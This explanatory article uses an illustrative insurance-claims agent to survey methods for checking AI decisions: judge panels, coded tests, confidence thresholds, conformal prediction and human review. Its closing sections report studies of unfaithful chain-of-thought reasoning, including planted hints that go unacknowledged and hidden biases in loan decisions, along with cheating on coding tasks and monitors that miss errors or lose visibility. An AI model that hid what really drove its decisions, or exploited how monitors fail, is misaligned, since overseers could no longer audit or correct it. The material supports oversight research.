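For nine judges the result is about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Kohli, who works at Apple, deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the accuracy figures are probably lower than they would be on clear-cut documents. But the shortage of independent votes persisted on easier tasks.

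Other studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

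Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on four-option science questions, the match rate rose from 65% to 77%. Voting still helped, and on the main mathematics benchmark a vote over eight runs captured about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning. Giving confident answers more weight did not reliably improve on this, as none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain vote.

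Voting can also do harm. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more runs make that answer more likely to win the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this happened to small models on most of the hard science problems it examined.

The correlation of 0.39 on Kohli's panel and the 0.08 reported for the Lyzr system measure the same quantity on different tasks. In the Lyzr bound for five runs, a correlation of 0.39 would give an error of about 2%, four times the error at 0.08. The insurer can't assume that either figure applies to household claims, but it can have several models decide past claims for which it knows the right answer and measure the share they all get wrong. No vote among those models could bring the error below that share.

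### Coded tests

Ordinary software can check some properties exactly, such as whether the invoice lines add up to the total, the payout is within the limit, or the money is going to the policyholder's account. These tests give the same result every time and, unlike a logical solver, don't require anyone to translate the agent's letter into logic. But they catch only the errors that someone anticipated. For example, a test that only compares the payout with the invoice amount can pass even if the invoice belongs to another claim.

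Developers can easily overrate their own tests because they tend to try them on the same errors they had in mind when writing the tests. *VerifiQuant* (2026), a system of coded checks for financial calculations, avoids this with a second set of questions labelled by experts who never saw the checks. The experts decided whether the system should answer each question with a number, ask for missing data, ask for clarification or refuse. A confident number counts as an error if the experts wanted the system to ask a question instead.

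A coded test and a model judge may disagree about the same work. In *AgentLTL* (2026), both checked whether an agent's tool records supported its answer in 1,917 runs. The coded test passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of runs, only slightly more than the 75% or so expected from two unrelated checks with those pass rates. These figures imply that the coded test rejected about six in ten of the answers that the judge passed, which contradicts *AgentLTL*'s interpretation that an answer had to pass the coded test to satisfy the judge.

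Disagreement between two checks can be useful if it means that they miss different errors. Suppose the illustrative insurer uses two verifiers, each with 80% recall, and flags a claim if either objects. Of the 500 wrong decisions, 20 get past both verifiers if their misses are independent, and 100 do if they miss the same errors. A test that recalculates the payout and a judge that reads the plumber's report are more likely to get close to 20 than two similar judges are. A second verifier also adds false alarms. If each independently flags 10% of correct decisions, together they would flag 19%.

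### Checks in a production agent

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluates Leni, an AI business analyst, and details what a check contributed to the working product. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni Inc., which develops the product, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

Leni's checks follow a loop of four stages: execute, observe, compare and correct. On spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook with a tool that doesn't compute formulas, so it has no access to their results. The office program LibreOffice then recalculates every formula, and separate code reads the values back. A small model trained for this purpose compares the values with the user's instructions. If it flags a problem, Claude attempts a repair and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

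The company tested the product on 400 spreadsheet tasks with known answers. The loop ran on 397 of them:

| | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Check flagged it | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

All eight flags were correct, but the check missed 32 of 40 errors, so its recall was only 20%. Among the workbooks it accepted, 8.2% were wrong, compared with 10.1% before the check. Its verdict was still right on 92% of tasks, another example of high agreement alongside low recall. A verifier with these rates would flag 100 claims a month for the illustrative insurer, all correctly. This would save handlers' time but leave 400 wrong decisions among the 9,900 accepted claims, a residual error of 4%. The check raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

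The full product solved 91.25% of the tasks, against 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Only 1.5 points of the 11-point difference came from the check, which added six solved tasks. The other 9.5 came from better prompts and the software around the model. The 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt, not from a new run under the same conditions.

Dastidar lists several comparisons for which the data are inconclusive. On GAIA, the research benchmark also used in the Princeton tests, Leni scored 75.2% on 165 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.0% to 81.1%. That interval includes the estimated scores of two rival agents, Genspark and Manus, and Leni's lead over OpenAI's Deep Research was not statistically significant. The check seemed to add about one point on GAIA, but the baseline was a rough internal estimate, so the study couldn't test its prediction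 that checks help more on longer tasks. A gain from 91% to 98% on 100 questions with false premises depended on seven questions and on model judges' verdicts. The company also didn't compare its loop with running the agent more times using the same amount of computing.

### Why a model is a poor check on itself

In another trial, the company had the Claude model that edited the workbook also do the comparison, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This suggests that a separate checker helps, but the difference is one percentage point and comes from single runs, and Dastidar regards differences below about three points as unresolved. The trial also didn't include a large model from another supplier, so the small model's advantage may come from its training rather than its independence.

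Research on self-correction supports the concern. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models often fail to correct their reasoning without an outside signal, and sometimes make it worse. They have more trouble finding errors than fixing them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle errors in their own output and the same kind of errors from an outside source. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed to correct 41.4%. Newer models may do better. Models also corrected more of their own errors when researchers inserted words that signal a correction, which suggests that they have the ability but don't reliably use it. *Med-REFL* (2025) cites related work in which reasoning models' reflections mostly confirmed their first answer.

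Automatic correction remains risky even with an outside check, because the agent may respond to a false alarm by changing a correct decision to a wrong one. With the illustrative verifier, 400 of the 1,350 flags are real. If the agent repairs 75% of those, the rate in Dastidar's study, it fixes 300 decisions. But it also reconsiders 950 correct decisions, and if it changes more than 32% of them to wrong ones, the insurer ends up with more errors than without the verifier.

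## Confidence thresholds and human review

An insurer that doesn't trust its AI agent to repair its own mistakes can give each decision a confidence score, set a threshold, and have handlers review every claim that scores below it. Researchers call this selective prediction, where a system acts only on the answers it is confident about.

Suppose the handlers at the insurer in the example have time to review 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims, and correct 90% of the wrong decisions they review. If they pick claims at random, they see 100 of the 500 wrong decisions, correct 90 and leave 410. If they instead review the 2,000 decisions with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 60% of the errors, they see 300, correct 270 and leave 230. Selecting by confidence therefore prevents another 180 errors for the same workload.

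Of the 230 remaining errors, 200 are among the 8,000 claims that nobody reviewed, and the handlers missed the other 30. The insurer accepts 80% of claims without review, a share called its coverage. The residual error among those claims, also called the selective risk, is 2.5%.

The best threshold depends on what reviews and errors cost. If a wrong payment costs $400 on average, the expected loss from a payment is $400 multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. A review that costs $18 and prevents 90% of that loss is worthwhile when the chance is above 5% (the $18 and $400 are illustrative). If a wrongful refusal does $2,000 of harm, the break-even chance is 1%, so the insurer should review refusals with an error chance between 1% and 5%, even though it would not review payments in that range. This calculation requires calibrated confidence, but an insurer that reviews a fixed number of decisions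 only needs scores that rank them well by their chance of error.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the agent for a percentage. But the model generates that percentage as it generates any other text, so it need not match the agent's observed success rate.

Token probabilities are a less direct source of confidence scores. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "covered" gets 52% and "excluded" gets 47%, the decision was close. But a similar split between "refuse" and "decline" reflects only uncertainty about wording, and most tokens in a long chain of thought don't decide the claim. The insurer also needs a supplier that provides the probabilities.

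Agreement between runs is the most expensive of these sources. The insurer could run the agent five times on each claim, at about five times the cost, and trust a unanimous result more than a three-to-two split. Like a majority vote, this can't expose a mistake that the agent repeats on every run.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared ways of estimating confidence in 347,496 answers from six reasoning models to questions in law, medicine, finance, mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers trained their estimators on ten datasets and tested them on six others, which reasonably approximates the situation of a business facing new kinds of cases.

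The table gives the AUROC for three of the methods. It also converts each result into errors at the illustrative insurer, assuming the scores of right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Errors found in the least confident 20% | Wrong decisions left, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random review) | 50% | 20% | 410 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 60.3% | 31% | 360 |
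| Token-probability statistics | 63.9% | 36% | 340 |
| A separate model that reads the reasoning | 67.2% | 40% | 320 |
| The insurer in the example | About 80% | 60% | 230 |

The example therefore assumed a better ranking than any in the benchmark. With the best of those, the same 2,000 reviews would leave about 320 errors instead of 230. Estimators that use the models' internal activations did no better, with an AUROC of at most 65.9%.

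Stated confidence was also badly calibrated. It differed from accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 18 for token statistics and 16 for the model that read the reasoning. When the researchers converted the scores into verdicts of right or wrong, stated confidence identified only 14% of the wrong answers.

The tested models had about 4 to 33 billion parameters and open weights, which anyone can download and run. Larger commercial models may rate themselves more accurately. A language model graded the open-ended answers, so some labels may be wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also left out agreement between runs because generating several long answers to every question would have cost too much, so their results don't show whether repeated runs would be worth the expense for a business.

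### Conformal prediction

The insurer can use scores to decide which claims to review first, but cannot tell from the scores alone which threshold will keep errors below a chosen rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from labelled cases, and it works with scores from any model.

Imagine that the agent estimates repair costs, and the insurer wants a range around each estimate that will contain the true cost at least 95% of the time. It would proceed as follows:

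1. Collect 999 past claims with known repair costs that nobody used to develop the agent.
2. Have the agent estimate each cost, and record how far it was from the true one.
3. Sort the 999 differences from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 999 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 950, and take the 950th difference. Say it is $600.
5. For every new claim, report the agent's estimate plus or minus $600.

If the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a combined ranking. In 950 of those places, it is no larger than the 950th of the old differences, so the range has a 95% chance of containing the true cost.

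The only statistical assumption is that the 1,000 claims are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The agent's estimates don't have to be good, but worse estimates lead to a wider range, so the insurer has to send more claims to its handlers. For instance, if the agent estimates $4,700 and the range extends to $5,300, a handler should look at the claim because it could exceed the policy limit of $5,000.

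### Removing unsupported statements

The same ranking argument applies to text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a model's answer into separate statements, score each one and delete those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they use labelled answers and find how strict the filter must be to leave only true statements in each.

For example, a letter might contain four statements, scored at 95%, 90%, 70% and 40%, of which the claim file supports all but the one at 70%. Removing that statement requires a threshold just above 70%, which also deletes the supported statement at 40%. The insurer finds the required threshold for each of 999 letters, sorts the thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 950th. On average, at least 95% of new letters will then contain no unsupported statement. If raising the threshold never restores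 a deleted statement, and no two letters need the same threshold, the theorem also limits this average to at most 95.1%, so the filter is hardly stricter than necessary for the scores it has.

With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the statements. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but the guarantee holds for any model, and a newer one should lose fewer statements.

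An empty answer counts as correct under this method because it contains nothing false. If the filter emptied 40 of every 100 letters, all the errors would be in the other 60. A 5% error rate across all the letters would then be an 8.3% rate among those customers receive. The filter may also remove the sentence about the 30-day limit from a letter that promises cover. The letter may then contain only true statements and still cause a customer to report too late.

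Reasoning is also difficult to filter because its statements depend on each other. If the filter deletes the plumber's finding that a joint had seeped for months but keeps the conclusion that the policy excludes the leak, the refusal no longer has a basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this with a graph of which statements rely on which, so that the filtered argument remains coherent. However, *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the method requires the true dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

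### What an average guarantee leaves out

A conformal guarantee is an average over all cases, so it does not show whether a particular letter is right. Suppose 10% of the insurer's letters concern storms and 90% concern other damage. If 68% of the storm letters and 98% of the others are free of unsupported statements, the overall figure is 95%. The guarantee holds even though almost a third of the storm letters contain an unsupported statement.

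The insurer could set a separate threshold for storm claims if it had enough labelled storm letters and chose the groups of claims in advance. The guarantee would still be an average, now over storm claims, and could hide a problem with hail damage to old roofs.

Like a test result, the guarantee stops holding when the mix of cases, the policy wording or the model changes. If storms account for 40% of letters in a bad month, the share without unsupported statements falls to 86%. Because the scores don't show which statements are false, the insurer would not notice the drop from them alone, and someone has to keep labelling a sample of recent letters.

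The 5% error rate is an average over many possible sets of 999 labelled cases. An insurer has only one such set, so the long-run error rate of its threshold will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. A business that must stay below 5% should therefore aim for a lower rate or test the chosen threshold on fresh cases.

### Choosing a review policy and testing it

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test on fresh cases. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a procedure for finding the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target.

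The trial used 750 clinical audits. In one type, the agent reads the record of an intensive-care patient and decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the scan time and the right blood tests, apply the clinical standard and cite its evidence. It answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence as a percentage.

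The researchers ran 16 agent systems on every case and split the cases at random into two halves. On the first 375, they chose the confidence threshold that needed the least review to reach the target plus a margin of five percentage points. They then froze the threshold and applied it to the other 375. They calculated reliability as:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

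A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on this figure reached the target. Both the margin and the fresh cases mattered. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the margin and 46% without it. At a target of 76%, GLM-5.2 needed the least review (10.9%) and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it did not qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%.

In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy working alone on the first half of the cases (72.8% and 72.5%). To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the cases to reviewers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 68%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 sent reviewers about a third more cases.

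The share of cases sent to review depends on how many confidence levels an agent uses, as well as on ranking quality. Some agents use so few levels that a small change in the threshold sends a large block of cases to review. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different confidence values, and the procedure sent all its cases to reviewers. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 systems, at 71%, but had to send 61.9% of its cases to review because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

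A single confidence threshold can also let through more errors for one type of decision than another. Across all the systems, "yes" verdicts were right 85.6% of the time and "no" verdicts 65.7%, but the average stated confidence was 89% for both. If an insurer's agent behaved this way when paying or refusing claims, a single threshold would let through too many wrong refusals, so the insurer should examine payments and refusals separately.

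### A low target and assumed reviewers

A target of 76% allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. Few businesses would accept that error rate for refused claims, and the illustrative agent already gets 95% right without review. The two systems exceeded the target on the held-out cases, with estimated reliabilities of 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. But at a target of 85%, every system had to send over 90% of its cases to reviewers, leaving little benefit from automation.

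The reason lies in how the study modelled review. No clinician reviewed the flagged cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would reach the right verdict on 90% of whatever they received, which made 90% the highest reliability that any policy could achieve. They say plainly that this is an assumption and that the flagged cases may be harder than average. They also repeated the analysis with other values:

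| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap between the two systems almost disappears with perfect reviewers and grows to 27 points with weaker ones. The headline difference of about ten points therefore depends partly on the 90% assumption, although Sonnet 5 needs less review in every row.

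The assumed 90% also differs from the 90% in the insurance example, where handlers correct 90% of wrong decisions and leave the correct ones unchanged. If they instead got 90% of all reviewed claims right, 200 of the 2,000 claims with the lowest confidence would be wrong after review. With the 200 errors among unreviewed claims, the monthly total would be 400 instead of 230. Reviewing a random 2,000 claims would be worse than no review, because it would replace their 100 errors with 200 and raise the total from 500 to 600. An insurer with an accurate agent should therefore measure how often its handlers overturn correct decisions as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

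The share of cases needing review also depends on how success is defined. In the main analysis, an audit counted as correct if the verdict was right, even if the agent made a serious procedural error. About 22% of runs had such an error. When the researchers counted these runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70% across all systems and targets.

### How often reviewers miss errors

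Most measurements of real reviewers come from medicine, and they vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues examined a task similar to a claims handler's job of approving letters. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts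 without any edits. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

If the insurer's handlers corrected only 30% of the wrong decisions they saw, roughly the rate in that study, reviewing the 2,000 claims with the lowest confidence would fix 90 errors and leave 410. Random review by handlers who correct 90% would give the same result, so weak reviewers would cancel the entire benefit of a good ranking.

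Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI product.

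Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given advice without them. The summary describes no comparison group of untrained doctors, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

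Other studies are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, a cut of almost 90% and about the rate assumed for the insurer's handlers. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked on that case removed it and the least experienced did not, but one error is too few to estimate a rate.

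The contrast may come from how easily a reviewer can spot the fault. A doctor knows without looking anything up that she applied no splint, but a handler checking a refusal has to open the file, find the plumber's report and read the exclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Missing content is especially hard to notice, according to *For the record*, because the reviewer has to recognise something that isn't there.

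Careful review also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. A claims handler who works through every flagged decision again from the claim file may likewise save no time compared with deciding the claim from the start.

An insurer can measure how often its handlers correct wrong decisions by mixing past claims with known wrong decisions into their queue, with safeguards so that none of these decisions reaches a customer. If the handlers correct 54 of 60, the observed rate is 90%, but the insurer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 81%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower figure when a business qualifies a review policy. The insurer should also include past claims with correct decisions, to measure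 how often handlers overturn them.

Giving handlers the agent's reasons may not help them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A well-argued refusal letter could make a handler less likely to reopen the file. The insurer could test this by showing the planted decisions to some handlers with the agent's letter and to others without it.

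## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A handler who reads the agent's reasons before approving a refusal assumes that the agent acted on them. An insurer assumes the same if it stores the agent's chain of thought for every claim as a record of how the agent decided. Researchers test this assumption by changing what a model reads, or what it has written so far, and comparing the effect on its answer with what its reasoning mentions.

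### Planting a hint

In the most common experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question and picks, say, B. The researcher then asks the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion. The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 by showing that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning (Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026).

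Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adding six kinds of hint to questions from two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

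Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and collected 10,276 switched answers. The models' scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong link to size. The kind of hint mattered too:

| Planted hint | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
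| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The first row should be about an insurer whose claim files contain earlier decisions by the same agent. Those decisions might influence the agent, and it might not mention them in its reasoning.

A model's faithfulness rate depends on how it is measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the supplier had updated the model, or Young's judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Within Young's study, two ways of judging the same answers gave averages of 69.7% and 82.6%. Chance can also affect the score, because models sometimes change their answers between runs even without a hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this effect by using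 open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so the model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by luck.

Models acknowledge a hint much less often in the final answer than in the chain of thought. In a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a reader who sees only the answer misses 55.4% of the cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In another 11.8% of influenced cases, neither text acknowledges it. At the insurer, the refusal letter is the final answer, so an auditor who reads only the letters is using the less informative source.

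### Cutting the reasoning short

Another test changes the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing early on, the remaining sentences did not help produce it. Researchers call such text post-hoc reasoning because the model writes it after reaching its answer. Lanham's group also inserted mistakes and paraphrased sentences to see whether the answer changed. According to Young, how much the answer depended on the text varied substantially between tasks.

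An insurer could try this on the refused kitchen floor claim. Suppose the agent's chain of thought lists the documents in the file, discusses the plumber's report and then applies the exclusion for gradual leaks. If the insurer cuts the text off after the list of documents and the agent still refuses the claim, then the refusal did not depend on its discussion of the report.

That result would not prove the stated reason false. The agent may have taken in the plumber's finding while reading the file, decided to refuse because of it, and then reported that reason accurately. The opposite result would not prove the reasoning complete either, since an agent can depend on every sentence it writes and still be influenced by something it leaves out. Lanham and colleagues make both points.

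### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and asked each question separately ten times. Asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked the reverse, it often argued that comparing locations across continents was meaningless, and wrongly answered no.

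Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of reversed questions as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points less accurate on one version than on the other and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no. GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, on 0.04%. These low rates are consistent with the hint experiments, which count only answers that a hint changed. Reversed questions also reveal only influences strong enough to make a model contradict itself. The researchers add that a question's wording may affect which facts a model recalls, which could produce the same pattern without any rationalisation.

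*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a later study of loans, hiring and university admissions, is closer to claims work. A language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might sway a decision. The researchers then produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor, gave both to the model under test and compared its decisions. They reported a factor as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions but was cited in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

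In a test on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. When two versions of an application received different decisions, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of pairs. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one version.

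An effect of this size is easy to miss in individual files. If having two earlier claims raised the illustrative agent's refusal rate by 3.7 percentage points, the agent would refuse 37 more of every 1,000 customers with that history, and each refusal letter could cite a genuine exclusion.

### What a reader can detect

A business may only need to know whether its agent ignored a document or tried to get round a payment limit, and may not need a complete account of how the agent reached its decision. Monitorability is the extent to which a reader, human or machine, can detect a particular behaviour from the available text. Incomplete text can still reveal the behaviour, but a reader may be unable to assess even an accurate text if it is too technical.

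Korbak and colleagues made the case in 2025 for monitoring models' chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, a paper from that year co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over agents. Results on deliberate cheating support the claim that it is valuable. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors that read advanced models' reasoning reliably caught those models cheating on coding tasks, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026).

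But success at detecting one behaviour is little evidence that others can be detected. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a panel of three OpenAI models the reasoning that other models had written about security flaws in software, along with the code and the reference answer. The panel had to label each analysis "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". For one model's analyses, it chose the right label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, it gave the label "incorrect" to only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Tests of the first model's internal activity had given some evidence that its written reasoning was connected to its answers, but this did not help the panel judge the analyses.

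In the study's other experiment, a monitor identified which answers a planted hint had changed. A simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the experiment did not show that the reasoning text had helped.

A monitor can also look better than it is if it is given the correct answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), eight models looked for errors in 237 step-by-step physics solutions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed, rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when they also received the correct answer. But the answer gave no measurable help with the 24 solutions that reached the right result through faulty reasoning. When the correct answer was replaced with the solution's own wrong one, the share of faulty solutions they flagged fell by 66 percentage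 points. The models were largely comparing final answers, so an insurer that tests a monitor on past claims should withhold the original handler's decision.

### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into the text

The main theoretical argument for monitoring written reasoning is that a model can do only so much in one pass through its layers, so it must write down intermediate results during a long task. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the known failures came from tasks the model could do without writing anything, so the text was only a justification added afterwards. On this view, hard tasks should be safer to monitor, because the model needs the text to do them.

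Bürger and colleagues tested the argument on a difficult medical diagnosis task. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then compared how often it was right with and without a particular fact in the patient's record. The minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced is:

(success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

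For example, if the model is right in 50% of runs when the record gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The formula assumes that including a fact in the record doesn't raise the share of runs in which the model is right without being influenced by that fact.

In the tests, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning, even though the model had to write out its reasoning to reach these diagnoses.

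This happens because a task can require written reasoning without requiring it for every factor. A model may need many steps to convert and compare laboratory values, but only a single pass to take the patient's sex into account. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to become visible in the written reasoning only when using it takes many passes in a row, but their experiments did not reach that many. They tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so the percentages may differ in larger commercial systems.

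The claims agent's written reasoning probably doesn't show that it used the two earlier claims, because noticing that a customer has claimed before takes almost no reasoning. A monitor is more likely to catch an agent that compares invoices across several files to build a case for refusal, because the agent would probably have to write some of that work down.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The boundary between easy and hard tasks also moves as models improve. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial".

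OpenAI measured how much Astra's chain of thought revealed by having GPT-5.6 Sol act as a monitor and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had affected its answer. The monitor saw either the chain of thought alone, the actions and final outputs alone, or all three. Astra's chain of thought revealed less than its predecessor's, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. On several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. It remained on two, including a set of health questions in which a planted change shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning justified them as if Astra had reached them independently. However, Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the planted change more often than its predecessor's did.

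Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from hard tasks, because models may no longer need to write out their reasoning for tasks that once required it.

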